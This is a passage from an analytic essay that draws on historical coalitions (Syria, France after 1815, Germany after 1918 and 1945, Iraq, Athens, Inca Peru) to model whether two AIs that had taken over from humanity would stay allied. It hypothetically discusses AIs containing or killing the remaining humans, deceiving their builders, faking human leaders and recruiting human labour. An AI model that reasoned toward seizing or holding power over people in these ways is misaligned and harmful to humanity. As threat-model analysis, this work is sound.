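Schulhofer-Wohl (2020), in *On-Side fighting in civil war*, offers a simpler account of when allies turn on each other. He defines on-side fighting as violence between armed groups that remain on the same side of a war's main dispute, whether they support the government or oppose it. The definition excludes switching to the enemy and splits within a single group. One of his examples is the Spanish Civil War, in which Communists on the Republican side suppressed Trotskyists and Anarchists while all three were still fighting Franco.

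Schulhofer-Wohl argues that every armed group divides its resources between surviving now and getting what it wants after the war. When the enemy might destroy it, the group puts survival first and benefits from cooperating with its allies. When the danger recedes, it can use its resources to weaken the allies who will compete with it for power later. Allies fight each other ("on-side fighting") only if their goals are incompatible and they perceive no enemy threat to their survival. If their goals are compatible, they cooperate whether or not the enemy is dangerous.

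He tests this on the first years of the Syrian civil war, from March 2011 to August 2013. He compares four provinces where groups on the same side fought each other with a fifth where they did not, and uses detailed records of deaths to track how much danger their common enemy posed to them. The evidence supports his theory. Comparing provinces is valuable because the usual explanations, such as the number of groups, foreign money or the overall balance of power, cannot easily explain why allies fight in one place while cooperating in another.

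Deaths are an imperfect measure of danger, though. Groups about to attack each other may pull fighters back from the front, so a drop in deaths at the enemy's hands could be a result of the quarrel rather than its cause. Two and a half years of one war is also a narrow basis for a general rule.

On Schulhofer-Wohl's theory, a residual threat restrains A only if it endangers A's survival. Humans who could destroy some of A's power lines every year would not meet that standard. A hidden group that might build a rival AI could restrain A, provided A knew or suspected that the group existed. The Syrian results also suggest that a coalition need not break everywhere at once. A and B might cooperate in a region with many rebellious technicians and fight over a region with none. However, a local war might be hard to contain if the two systems can attack each other over a network.

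Schulhofer-Wohl and Pischedda disagree about declining allies. Schulhofer-Wohl argues that on-side fighting occurs only when there is no serious enemy threat, whereas Pischedda argues that a group in a window of vulnerability may gamble on attacking its rival even when the fight would do it great harm. If Schulhofer-Wohl is right, humans who could still destroy A would keep it from attacking B, however fast A was falling behind. If Pischedda is right, A might attack anyway, because it could face a choice between likely defeat now and certain defeat later. Pischedda's view is closer to the bargaining models, in which a large enough power shift can outweigh almost any harm from war.

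It may also be unclear which dispute is the main one. In Yugoslavia during the Second World War, the royalist Chetniks and the communist Partisans both fought the German occupation, but by the end of 1941 they were fighting each other. Schulhofer-Wohl does not count this as on-side fighting, because the two groups cared most about whether Yugoslavia would be a monarchy or a socialist state after the war. The Chetniks saw the Partisans as their main enemy and collaborated with the occupiers against them. If A and B care mostly about which of them will shape the future, they are in a similar position, and their alliance against humanity would be incidental to a conflict that had already begun.

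### From rebels to AIs

Competition for the same resources seems to apply well to AIs. Rebel groups that share an ethnicity need the same villages, and A and B would need the same energy, chips and metals. The more alike the two systems were, the more useful each would find the other's equipment. Ruthenis expects similar AIs to cooperate because they reason alike, but similarity gave the rebel groups Pischedda studied more to fight over. Both effects could occur in AIs, since two systems can reason alike without needing the same hardware. An AI that ran on ordinary chips would gain less from robbing another AI whose hardware it could not use.

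AIs might absorb a rival's assets more easily than rebels do. Captured fighters have to be fed and persuaded, and may desert, whereas a captured data centre will run whatever software A installs. But B could wreck its chips before losing them or leave hostile programs behind, so A would have to check everything it took.

The case for a containment coalition is weaker if one member can easily absorb another's strength. Suppose that guarding humanity takes 60 units of strength, and that A has 50 and B has 30. A needs help, so it has a reason to keep the peace unless it can take enough of B's strength by force. If A loses 5 units beating B and captures 20 of B's units intact, it will have 65 and can guard the humans alone. A's need for B's strength protects B only if A would gain more from B as a partner than from capturing what B has. If the fighting wrecked most of B's equipment, A might capture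 only 5 units and end up with 50, too few to hold the humans down.

Other features of civil wars have no clear counterpart in an AI takeover. Rebel groups sometimes need each other badly because they usually fight a government stronger than themselves. Once an AI coalition has won, its enemy is far weaker than either member, and the lull that rebels wait for has become permanent. The rebel record is therefore more relevant to the last stage of a takeover than to the years afterwards. Rebels who lose can also flee abroad, as the ELF did, and outside states may pay rebel groups to fight each other or press them to stop. An AI that lost to its partner would have no neighbouring country to flee to, although it might hide copies of itself, and it would have no foreign patron unless a third AI existed.

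Some fighting between allied rebels may happen because commanders cannot control their men. An AI that could direct all its copies would be less likely to get into a war by accident this way.

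## Historical coalitions that tried to contain a beaten enemy

Rebel alliances are a guide to the last stage of a war, but the closest parallels for the years after victory are states that stayed allied to hold down a loser. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did this to France after 1815. The victors of the First World War tried to keep Germany disarmed, and several members of the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 spent the next twelve years trying to stop it from rebuilding its arsenal. All three coalitions eventually split. Whether the beaten enemy delayed or caused the split depends on what each victor feared, what they built to guard against it, when and why they first seriously disagreed, and how dangerous the loser still was at that point.

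### France after 1815

The four allies had already beaten Napoleon in 1814. He escaped from exile on Elba the next spring and retook France in three weeks, so they had to beat him again. The allies therefore feared French politics as much as the French army, since another upheaval could put a Bonaparte or a revolutionary government in command of the army.

In November 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the treaty of the Quadruple Alliance. They promised to keep Napoleon's family off the French throne, with all their forces if necessary, and to consult each other if revolution broke out in France again. Each would send 60,000 men if France attacked the allied troops stationed there. They also agreed to meet at fixed intervals and to keep their promises after the occupation ended. The occupation put 150,000 soldiers in northern and eastern France for at most five years. It also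 gave the French a strong reason to pay their war indemnity of 700 million francs.

These terms were deliberately mild. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, expected France to recover no matter what the allies did. As Davis recounts, Castlereagh opposed carving up the country because he thought this would provoke a war of revenge, and he was not sure the other allies, above all Russia, would help fight it. He preferred terms that all four allies would be willing to enforce.

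For a few years the arrangement worked. The French raised the money, and at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818 the allies agreed to withdraw their troops two years early and invited France to join their meetings. Davis describes this as turning a Quadruple Alliance into a Quintuple one. But the original four also renewed their alliance against France in a secret protocol, which they showed in confidence to the French prime minister. They gave up the garrison, the expensive part of containment, but kept their promise to act together if France became dangerous again.

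The first serious split after that came in 1820, over Naples. Revolutionaries there had forced a constitution on their king, and Austria, Russia and Prussia claimed a general right to put down such revolts. Castlereagh refused to join them because he held that the alliance existed to guard against France, not to police the internal affairs of other states. The split widened in 1823, when a French army of nearly 100,000 men crossed the Pyrenees to crush a liberal government in Spain. Britain opposed the invasion, but the other three members of the alliance against France approved it.

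France was therefore still capable of a major war when the coalition split. But the allies had changed their view of its intentions, because its restored king feared revolution as much as they did. They had disagreed about revolutions before the split, but that disagreement became more important than France once France no longer looked hostile. Davis points out that the four kept cooperating in some form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. But by then they were no longer containing France. All the powers recognised Napoleon's nephew when he made himself emperor in 1852.

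### Germany after 1918

The German army of November 1918 was beaten but intact, and it marched home in good order. The factories of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, were undamaged. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) describes how differently the allies saw the remaining threat. The French expected Germany to go to war again. The British had worried mostly about the German navy, and the armistice had already taken its submarines and interned its main warships. Within weeks of the ceasefire, Britain had lost much of its reason to fear Germany, and its government wanted to bring the troops home.

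French leaders had hoped to separate the Rhineland, the region along their border, from Germany. They settled for a temporary occupation, a permanent ban on German troops there, and promises from Britain and the United States to come to France's aid if Germany attacked. The French premier, Georges Clemenceau, called these promises "the keystone of European peace" (Lentin, *Trick or Treat*). Under the draft attached to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919), the British promise would come into force only when the Americans ratified theirs. The Senate never considered the American treaty (U.S. State Department, *Status of the Treaties of the Conference*). In March 1920 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that he was not withdrawing the guarantee but that an American refusal would create a new situation (Hansard, 1920).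 Both guarantees lapsed, which gave the French more reason to keep their remaining protections, the occupation and the inspection of German arms, for longer than the British thought sensible.

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines, poison gas and the General Staff that had planned its wars. Tanner counts about 400 Allied officers on the inspection commission, who could go anywhere in Germany at any time. They made more than 33,000 inspections and paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of what was found. By the spring of 1922 the Germans had destroyed nearly six million rifles and more than 100,000 machine guns. Nobody could say how many were left, because the inspectors had arrived after the army went home and never had a reliable count of its original weapons.

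Without such a count, the allies argued about motives. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) reports that in 1920 Marshal Foch, the French commander who oversaw the commission's work, wanted to accuse the Germans of "bad faith". Lloyd George asked whether they were unable to go faster in a country close to civil war, and the allies settled on "lack of goodwill". The inspectors also disagreed with each other. The British general in charge of armaments could find almost no definite violations, while the officers responsible for fortifications thought the Germans were deliberately stalling. Joint pressure still worked in May 1921, when the allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr and German disarmament sped up.

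The first serious split came in January 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations rather than weapons. The Spectator (1923) reported that Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, said his government's lawyers considered the occupation illegal. He also warned that Britain might have to act separately, in a note reproduced in TIME's *The Ruhr Second British Note*. The Germans refused to work with French or Belgian inspectors, and the British would not go on inspecting without their allies, so the search for weapons almost stopped for nearly two years. In the same year the allies changed the commission's voting rule from a majority, under which France had four of nine votes, to unanimity, which gave the British a veto and slowed the work further.

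Davis does not count the Ruhr as a break between allies, because Britain did nothing to stop the French and both governments still saw Germany as the main danger, differing only about how to meet it. 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016) gives more weight to rivalry among the victors. The French premier, Raymond Poincaré, expected Germany to "fall to pieces", Britain and America opposed French dominance of Europe as much as German dominance, and the Belgians joined the occupation partly to restrain the French. The two accounts are compatible, since allies can fear the same enemy and still worry about what a partner will gain by dealing with it, as B might if A sent its robots into human settlements in B's territory.

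Inspections resumed in September 1924, while French troops were still in the Ruhr. According to Tanner, the inspectors found that Germany had complied in about 95% of cases. Burns and Urquidi list the remaining violations, including a revived General Staff and illegal short-term recruits. Relations improved in 1925, when the French left the Ruhr and Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements. The British became impatient to end the inspections. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army was obtaining aircraft, bombs and poison gas from the Soviet Union. Days later the allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors anyway, and the commission closed on 31 January 1927. Its final report went to the League of Nations. In November 1933 the minister Anthony Eden told Parliament that the report was still in the League's archives (Hansard, 1933). That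 same week, newspapers printed parts of it at the urging of a Belgian senator. *Germany's Obligations*, one such newspaper account held by Papers Past, describes hidden arms, militarised police and an army that trained for war.

Germany's hidden military capabilities were real but small. The army tested tanks, aircraft and gas in the Soviet Union, and the navy paid for submarine design in the Netherlands. In 1931 the army had ten working tanks and seventy aircraft. As late as March 1933 it had only enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. Burns and Urquidi, who draw on research in captured German documents, conclude that inspectors and ordinary intelligence missed no important evasion, and that rearmament did not speed up noticeably when the inspectors left. The allies had difficulty agreeing to act on what they knew.

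That difficulty grew worse as Germany became more dangerous. In August 1933, half a year after Hitler took power, the French sent the British a dossier of German violations. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the Foreign Office, hoping for a general disarmament treaty, refused to endorse it. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned the French that taking the matter to the League would bring "a direct conflict between our two countries". In March 1935 Hitler announced an army of 550,000 men. Three months later Britain signed a separate naval agreement with him, which in effect ended the treaty's limits on the German fleet. When his troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France would not march without British support, which Britain refused, and neither used force. The lapsed guarantee of 1919 had been meant to protect France if the Rhineland clauses failed.

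Britain and France did go to war with Germany together in 1939, so the danger eventually held them together, or reunited them. By then containment had collapsed and Germany was a match for both. Italy and Japan, two other victors that had supplied inspectors, fought on Germany's side. If A and B needed a threat of that size to reunite them, humans would first have to recover most of what they had lost.

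### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

The coalition that freed Kuwait stopped well short of Baghdad. Tanner attributes this to the limits of the United Nations mandate, unease among Arab governments and Washington's fear that Iraq would break apart. Saddam Hussein stayed in power and still had part of his army and chemical weapons, which he had used against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. The victors feared that he would keep those weapons, build nuclear ones and attack his neighbours again.

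The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. United Nations inspectors could search the whole country. Tanner notes that they carried out the disarmament themselves, whereas the inspectors of the 1920s had left the destruction to the Germans. A trade embargo would remain until Iraq complied. American, British and French aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over the north from 1991 and the south from 1992, at first to protect Kurds and Shia Muslims from Saddam's forces.

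In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its forbidden weapons to hide how much it had made. No inspectors were present and Iraq didn't keep proper records, so the inspectors, who knew roughly what it had bought and produced, couldn't account for all of it. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had loaded bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, which made its later denials harder to believe. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its stocks, which was largely true, but they had no way to confirm it.

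The first serious split came in 1996. Iraqi troops entered the Kurdish city of Erbil that August, and the United States responded with missile strikes and a larger southern no-fly zone. France refused to patrol the added strip and left the northern patrols at the end of the year. In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, complaining of Iraqi obstruction, and did not return for almost four years. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days after the inspectors left, and France then stopped patrolling the south as well.

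The allies had fallen out over the use of force and over when to end the embargo. France and Russia wanted to offer Iraq a way out, and both had commercial reasons to do so, including unpaid Iraqi debts and prospective oil contracts. American officials suggested that the embargo might last as long as Saddam stayed in power, which left him little reason to cooperate. About a year into the inspections, in a chapter of Tanner's 1992 book, Johan Molander had already identified the question of how to end such controls as one of their weak points.

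By 1996 Iraq could still attack the Kurds but was much less dangerous to its neighbours than it had been in 1990, and the stockpiles that the allies feared most were gone. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a largely American search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme. The team found a few old chemical shells and evidence that Saddam hoped to resume some of this work once the embargo ended. It also concluded that he had kept outsiders unsure whether he still had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

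Suspicion that Iraq had forbidden weapons, which mostly didn't exist, kept the United States and Britain flying patrols together for twelve years, but it also separated them from France and Russia. In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to send inspectors back, and by March 2003 they had found no stockpiles. The French wanted to continue the search. The American and British governments took the gaps in Iraq's records as signs of concealment, and invaded. French leaders had also thought that Iraq might have forbidden weapons, so the quarrel was mainly about how much doubt to tolerate. The American and British governments would tolerate so little that more inspections could not have satisfied them.

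### Whether the threat united the allies

| | France after 1815 | Germany after 1918 | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victors feared | Revolution, a Bonaparte, renewed conquest | For France, a German recovery; for Britain, first the German navy and later economic disorder | Hidden weapons and new attacks on neighbours |
| Machinery | Alliance, regular meetings, occupation until 1818 | Arms limits, inspectors until 1927, occupation until 1930 | Inspectors, trade embargo, no-fly zones |
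| First serious split | 1820 | 1923 | 1996 |
| Cause | Whether to put down revolutions in other countries | How to collect reparations | Use of force and when to end the embargo |
| Was the loser still dangerous? | Strong army but a friendly government | Weak then, very dangerous by 1936 | Able to attack the Kurds; feared stockpiles already gone |

All three coalitions split about four or five years after the peace or ceasefire, though the losers were in very different condition by then. With only three cases, the similar timing may be a coincidence. Either way, the danger the losers posed doesn't explain it well. The allies were more united against Germany in 1921, when it was nearly helpless, than in 1934, when it was rearming fast.

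Fear of the loser helped hold these coalitions together for a while. It produced the Quadruple Alliance and the joint ultimatum of 1921, and it kept two members of the Iraq coalition together to the end. Fear united the allies best when they faced the same danger and had agreed in advance on a limited response to it. Castlereagh's arrangement came closest to this, and it is the only one of the three in which the first serious split had nothing to do with how to treat the loser.

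One reason is that allies can judge the same danger differently. In the calculation with A and B, the two AIs shared one estimate of how likely humans were to recover. Suppose instead that their estimates differ, and that guarding the humans uses 2 units of each AI's resources a year. A thinks stopping would create a 10% chance of losing 50 units, an expected loss of 5, so it wants to continue. B puts the chance at 2%, an expected loss of 1, so it wants to stop. If A continues alone, B is protected without contributing, but it has to put up with A's guards and sensors and may come to see them as a bigger problem than the humans. Many in Britain felt this way about French troops on the Rhine.

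Better information might not settle such a dispute. In 1933 the British and French agreed on nine tenths of the evidence about German weapons and still could not act together, because they wanted different things from Germany. AIs that shared every sensor reading might also fail to act together if one of them had more to lose from a human recovery or more to gain from using human labour.

Past cases of hidden weapons give little support to the idea that uncertainty alone could hold the victors together. Germany's secret weapons programmes didn't unite the allies even when newspapers exposed them. Iraq's nonexistent stockpiles did unite Washington and London, but they already agreed about Saddam and had other reasons to work together. A and B have incompatible goals and no long friendship, so they might resemble Washington and Paris more than Washington and London.

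Containment can also prolong the threat. Tanner argues that letting foreign officers search anywhere humiliated the Germans, and that the political damage eventually outweighed any gain in security. Wilhelm Groener, a former German general, claimed in 1933 that the ban on conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. He had an obvious interest in blaming the treaty. Even if he was right, defeated humans would probably lack the industry that let Germany act on its resentment.

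None of these splits led directly to a war between the victors. Britain did not fight France over Spain or the Ruhr, and France did not fight America over Iraq. Allies can stop containing an enemy and still remain at peace with each other for other reasons, such as trade, exhaustion or public opinion. It is unclear how many of those reasons would apply to A and B.

### Limits of the comparison

These three well-known cases were chosen because the victors tried to contain the loser for years, so they can't be used to calculate how often such coalitions last. Tanner remarks that formal control of a loser's weapons has been surprisingly rare. Victors turn to it when a war ends before they have destroyed the enemy's forces. They don't need it when they take over the whole country, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945. An AI takeover would by definition be closer to the situation in 1945, so A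 and B might have much less to contain together than the victors did in 1815, 1918 or 1991.

The victors in these cases also could not, or would not, kill the whole population that worried them, so French, German and Iraqi recovery remained possible for as long as the allies kept watch. A and B could remove the danger, and any unity it gave them, by killing all the remaining humans. No government in these coalitions seriously considered doing that to its defeated enemy.

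The losers were also far closer in strength to the victors than humans might be to AIs. Germany in 1919 had about 60 million people to France's 39 million, and its army found a partner in the Soviet Union, which was outside the coalition. After a takeover, humans could find such a partner only if another AI had not joined the victors. If enemies this strong could not keep their conquerors united, much weaker ones seem less likely to. Of the three, Iraq was closest to the position humans might be in, because its economy was a tiny fraction of America's. When France left the patrols over Iraq, the Americans and British continued without it because they had never needed French aircraft to contain Iraq.

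## Historical cases in which the beaten side joined one of the victors

Some defeated peoples have found partners among the victors. Athens did so within ten years of its surrender to Sparta in 404 BC, some Inca nobles did so while the Spaniards were still conquering Peru, and both halves of Germany did so after 1945. In the 1920s, by contrast, Germany found its military partner, the Soviet Union, outside the coalition that had beaten it. The three cases of joining a victor can't show how often this happens, because all three are known for ending that way. They are more useful for working out what the defeated had to offer and whether the victors had already quarrelled when they wanted it.

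### Athens after 404 BC

Athens surrendered after twenty-seven years of war and a siege that starved many of its people. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, the Corinthians and Thebans, who had fought on Sparta's side, wanted to destroy the city, and many other Greeks agreed. The Spartans refused. They made the Athenians pull down the walls that protected their port, give up all but twelve ships, and follow Sparta in any war it chose.

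The Spartans said they would not enslave a Greek city that had done so much for Greece during the Persian invasions. Polyaenus, who compiled a book of military stratagems in the second century AD, gives a more self-interested reason. In the translation published by Attalus, the Spartan admiral Lysander argues that destroying Athens would make neighbouring Thebes more powerful, whereas an Athens under loyal tyrants could keep watch on the Thebans. Modern historians also tend to stress Sparta's distrust of Thebes, which had already profited from Athens's losses. The peace terms fit this explanation, because Sparta required Athens to fight in its wars, which gratitude alone would not explain. But Polyaenus wrote more than five hundred years after the event, and the online textbook Lumen Learning lists Lysander among those who wanted Athens destroyed and says a moderate faction under Pausanias,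 one of Sparta's kings, opposed them. The Spartans probably disagreed among themselves, and we don't know for certain who argued for what.

Thebes feared that a surviving Athens would become a Spartan outpost on its border, and it soon did. Sparta put thirty oligarchs in charge of Athens and later sent 700 soldiers to protect them. The Thebans, who had just voted to destroy Athens, began to shelter the oligarchs' opponents. According to a passage of Plutarch translated on Perseids, they gave the exiles weapons, money and a secret base. When the Spartan king Pausanias marched to Athens in 403 BC to intervene, Thebes and Corinth refused to send troops. By that autumn the exiles had restored democracy.

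In 395, when Sparta was about to invade Theban territory, Theban envoys asked Athens for an alliance. In Xenophon's version of their speech, they complained that Sparta had shared none of the spoils with its allies, and they promised Athens the leadership of everyone Sparta had wronged. They blamed the vote of 404 on one man. Some scholars think Xenophon invented most of the speech, but van Wijk (2021) argues in *Risky Business* that it probably gives the gist of what the envoys said. The Athenians voted unanimously to help. Corinth refused to march with Sparta and soon joined its enemies. Persia, whose money had helped Sparta win the earlier war, was by then fighting Sparta too and had the Athenian admiral Conon in its service.

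Athens had little military power to offer, and its port still had no walls. But it had infantry, experienced naval commanders, and enough prestige to bring other cities into the war. It was also close enough to Thebes to send help within days.

Twenty-five years later the Athenians changed sides again. Thebes had become the strongest power in Greece and had invaded Spartan territory, and the Spartans reminded the Athenians that Sparta had saved their city in 404. According to Xenophon, a speaker from Phlius added that Thebes would attack Athens next. Athens sent its full army to help Sparta. After sparing Athens, Sparta therefore had to fight it in one war before receiving its help in another.

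### Peru from 1536 to 1572

Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro conquered the Inca empire as partners. In 1533 Pizarro recognised a young prince, Manco Inca, as its ruler and expected him to obey. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cusco, the Inca capital, with tens of thousands of men. Fewer than 200 Spaniards defended the city, along with their native allies. Manco's generals wiped out several relief columns and attacked Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast.

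Almagro returned from Chile early in 1537, as the siege was failing. Cieza de León's *Guerras civiles del Perú*, a chronicle of the Spaniards' civil wars, opens with Almagro meeting an Inca garrison on his way to the Yucay valley near Cusco. Almagro tried to win Manco over, but the talks failed. In April he took Cusco from Pizarro's brothers Hernando and Gonzalo and imprisoned them. Both he and Francisco Pizarro claimed the city under royal grants whose boundary was unclear. In July, at Abancay, Almagro defeated a Spanish force that Pizarro had originally sent to rescue Cusco from the Incas.

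Pizarro and Almagro then negotiated, but their talks did not produce even a lasting truce. Prescott writes in *History of the Conquest of Peru* that Pizarro prepared for war the whole time. In April 1538 his brothers, with about 700 Spaniards, beat Almagro's 500 at Las Salinas, outside Cusco, and later executed Almagro. This differs from Ruthenis's account, in which the colonisers cheat the tribe together because they keep talking to each other.

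Active resistance therefore did not keep the conquerors united. Manco was still at large with an army, and he had nearly driven them out of the highlands a year earlier. It is less clear whether they would have fought each other at the height of the danger, in the summer of 1536, because Almagro was then too far away to fight anyone in Peru. By the time he returned, the Spaniards in Cusco no longer expected to die there. The timing fits Schulhofer-Wohl's view that allies with incompatible goals fight once the enemy no longer threatens their survival. But the Spaniards went on fighting each other for years while Manco raided them from Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains northwest of Cusco. Almagro's followers murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541, and Gonzalo Pizarro rebelled against the Spanish crown from 1544 to 1548.

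Both sides in the first of these wars wanted Inca help. Manco's half-brother Paullu had gone to Chile with Almagro, who made him Inca in Manco's place. According to the article *Paullu Inca*, Paullu helped Almagro win at Abancay and led 6,000 Incas at Las Salinas. After Almagro's defeat he joined the Pizarros, and in 1539 he went with Gonzalo to fight the Incas of Charcas, in what is now Bolivia. He could supply soldiers, porters, food and information, and many Incas obeyed him because of his royal birth.

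The conqueror Mancio Serra de Leguizamo said that the Spaniards could not have won Peru without Inca support. Such testimony should be read with some caution, because Spaniards and Incas often gave it to support claims for royal rewards. The summary of one inquiry, held at the request of Paullu's grandson, presents Paullu as a loyal ally and leaves out the war between the Pizarros and Almagro, in which he had fought on Almagro's losing side. Inca help was probably essential to the conquest as a whole, but it didn't decide every battle between Spaniards. Almagro lost at Las Salinas even with Paullu's 6,000 men on his side.

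Paullu kept his estates and died in Cusco in 1549. Manco gave refuge to several of Almagro's defeated followers, and in 1544 they murdered him, apparently hoping to earn a pardon. His sons held Vilcabamba until 1572. Rough country and long negotiations helped the small state survive, as did the civil wars, which gave the Spaniards more urgent enemies. After the crown had brought the colonists under control, a new viceroy sent an army to capture the last of the sons, Túpac Amaru, and had him beheaded.

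### Germany from 1945 to 1956

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France divided Germany into occupation zones and set up the Allied Control Council to govern it jointly. They all wanted to keep it disarmed. In February 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, sent Moscow a draft treaty under which the four powers would enforce German disarmament together for twenty-five years, with joint inspections. Byrnes said Stalin had promised two months earlier to support such a proposal (*Denial by Byrnes*, Papers Past).

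The treaty would have created a coalition to contain Germany, but Soviet officials advising Stalin saw it as a way for the Americans to recruit the Germans. Litvinov (1946), a former foreign minister, warned that the greatest danger was a demand for an early end to the occupation. He wanted the treaty to run for fifty years and to let any member act alone against violations. *Extract from a brief* (Novikov and Zarubin, 1946) collects the opinions of other senior officials. Andrei Andreev thought the Americans wanted to seem kinder to the Germans in order to win them over. Marshal Zhukov expected the Americans to get Soviet troops out of Germany and then demand their withdrawal from Poland. Solomon Lozovsky predicted "a German-British-American war against the Soviet Union" within several years if the Americans led a reunified Germany.

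The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, rejected the draft in July. The US State Department's *United States Delegation Record* (1946) shows that he asked for the treaty to last at least forty years, and Byrnes agreed on the spot. But Molotov also objected that the draft allowed the occupation to end without guaranteeing the 10 billion dollars in reparations that Moscow wanted, or the removal of Nazi influence from German life. Byrnes answered that earlier agreements already covered those matters, and that the Soviets had refused to let a joint team inspect factories in their zone.

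Fear of recruitment was probably only one cause of the refusal, since the dispute over reparations was real and officials writing for Stalin had good reason to sound suspicious. But the fear had some basis. In September, a day after the Americans and British had agreed to merge their zones, Byrnes (1946) told a German audience in his *Stuttgart Speech* that the treaty would have allowed a smaller occupation army. He also said that Germany should not become "a pawn or a partner" in a struggle between East and West. The proposal failed again in Moscow in April 1947. Papers Past's *Preventing German Rearmament* reports that the new secretary of state, George Marshall, blamed Molotov for adding demands that changed its character.

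Joint Allied government of Germany ended on 20 March 1948. Murphy (1948), the American political adviser in Germany, described the Control Council's last working meeting in a telegram to Washington. The Soviet commander, Marshal Sokolovsky, demanded to know what the Western powers had decided about Germany at a London conference held without the Soviets. When they would not tell him, he declared that the council no longer existed as an organ of government and walked out. In 1949 the occupation zones became two German states.

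Nobody in the West openly proposed arming the Germans until war broke out in Korea in June 1950. CVCE's *The need for German rearmament* counts 14 Western divisions in Europe at the time against more than 180 communist ones. West Germany could supply soldiers, and any war in Europe would probably start on its territory. In November 1950 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told the occupying powers in a secret note, summarised by CVCE, that his people would be readier to help defend Europe if the terms of the occupation changed. The historian Haftendorn (2005) writes that his government refused to provide mercenaries or "cannon fodder" and wanted its soldiers to be treated equally.

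In March 1952, according to Country Studies, Moscow made a rival offer to let Germany reunite and regain full sovereignty, with all foreign troops gone within a year, if it accepted its new eastern border and stayed neutral. Adenauer continued to pursue an alliance with the West. The French parliament nearly ended that effort in 1954 when it dropped a plan to put German soldiers into a common European army, because many of its members still feared Germany more than they wanted its help. The Western allies had to reassure France before they could recruit West Germany. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, and West Germany agreed not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

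West Germany joined NATO on 6 May 1955, one day after the occupation formally ended. East Germany became a founding member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact later that month and set up its own army early in 1956. By then, eleven years after the victors had disbanded the German army, both German states had armies, and they belonged to opposing alliances.

### What recruitment takes

A victor can recruit the defeated only if they have something it can't easily get elsewhere, it can protect them from its rivals, and they have some reason to believe its promises. West Germany met all three conditions. It planned to raise twelve divisions, almost as many as the West had in Europe in 1950. American troops already stood between it and the Soviet army. And its allies acted on their promises first, restoring its sovereignty in 1955 and getting the first German division only in 1957.

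Human labour would be worth bidding for only until the AIs became self-sufficient. Before then, A would want to recruit the workers in B's half of the world, who could slow down or sabotage B's factories. It would not need to recruit those in its own half, because it already controlled them.

Workers and engineers in B's half would also know how B's older power stations and networks were built. This knowledge might be valuable to A in the first months of a conflict, but A would no longer need these people once it had recorded what they knew. Paullu's porters and guides were in a stronger position because the Spaniards needed them for each new campaign.

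A hidden weapon, or a stored copy of an older AI, might be worth more than labour or knowledge. But people who had a weapon that could seriously damage B might be reluctant to hand it over, since it would probably be their only protection against A as well.

Paullu's legitimacy made him valuable, because thousands of people would follow an Inca of royal blood. A human president could likewise help A govern other humans, but A would gain from this only if their obedience was worth having. A might also be able to fake the president's voice and face, though this would not work on any older weapons or machines that still accepted orders only from authorised people and could detect a forgery.

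There is a strong case that humans would have nothing an AI needed. A German soldier in 1955 could do roughly what an American soldier could, so half a million Germans added a lot to Western strength. But suppose all the humans A could recruit would add 1% to what its robots could do. If A's robot workforce was doubling every year, it would grow by that much in about five days. B would be growing too, so an extra 1% could still matter if the two were almost exactly equal. Otherwise it would make little difference, and A might not think it worth the risk of arming people who hated it.

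A could not protect the humans who could do B the most harm, because they would be inside B's power stations and data centres. It could protect people in its own territory, but they could do B little harm from there. The Athenian exiles avoided this problem because Thebes was next door, so they could cross the border, arm themselves in safety and go back. Humans might do the same if A and B had divided the planet and people could slip across the border, but B would presumably watch it closely.

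People in the ancient cases, too, were often wrong to believe a victor's promises. Polyaenus reports that after Lysander captured the island of Thasos, many supporters of Athens went into hiding. He promised in a temple to forgive them, waited a few days until they came out, and had them killed. The Athenians had better grounds for trusting Thebes in 395, because the Thebans had armed the exiles at the risk of a quarrel with Sparta. Van Wijk suggests that many of those exiles were in the assembly that voted for the alliance. A would have no such record with humans. Their main evidence about its promises would be that it had deceived or overthrown the people who built it.

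A promise is also more believable when the stronger side will go on needing the weaker one. NATO needed West German soldiers for as long as the Soviet army stayed in central Europe, which was more than thirty years. Humans would therefore have most reason to trust A if neither AI could defeat the other quickly, because A would need the humans' help throughout a long stand-off. If A expected to win within a week, it would have little reason to keep its promise to them.

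Victors can also coerce the defeated into an alliance. Sparta tried this with Athens and lost control of the city in little more than a year. The Soviet Union was more successful in East Germany, where it kept a large army and used its tanks to put down an uprising in 1953. A could similarly coerce people wherever it had enough machines to watch them, but not inside B's territory, where their help would be worth most.

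### The risks of being useful

In all three cases the victors had begun to quarrel before one of them armed the defeated against another. Thebes and Corinth resented Sparta's control of the spoils and of Athens. Almagro and Pizarro disagreed about who owned Cusco. The occupiers of Germany quarreled over reparations and how to run the country years before they raised German armies. The chance to recruit the defeated made these quarrels more dangerous, but there is little evidence that it started them.

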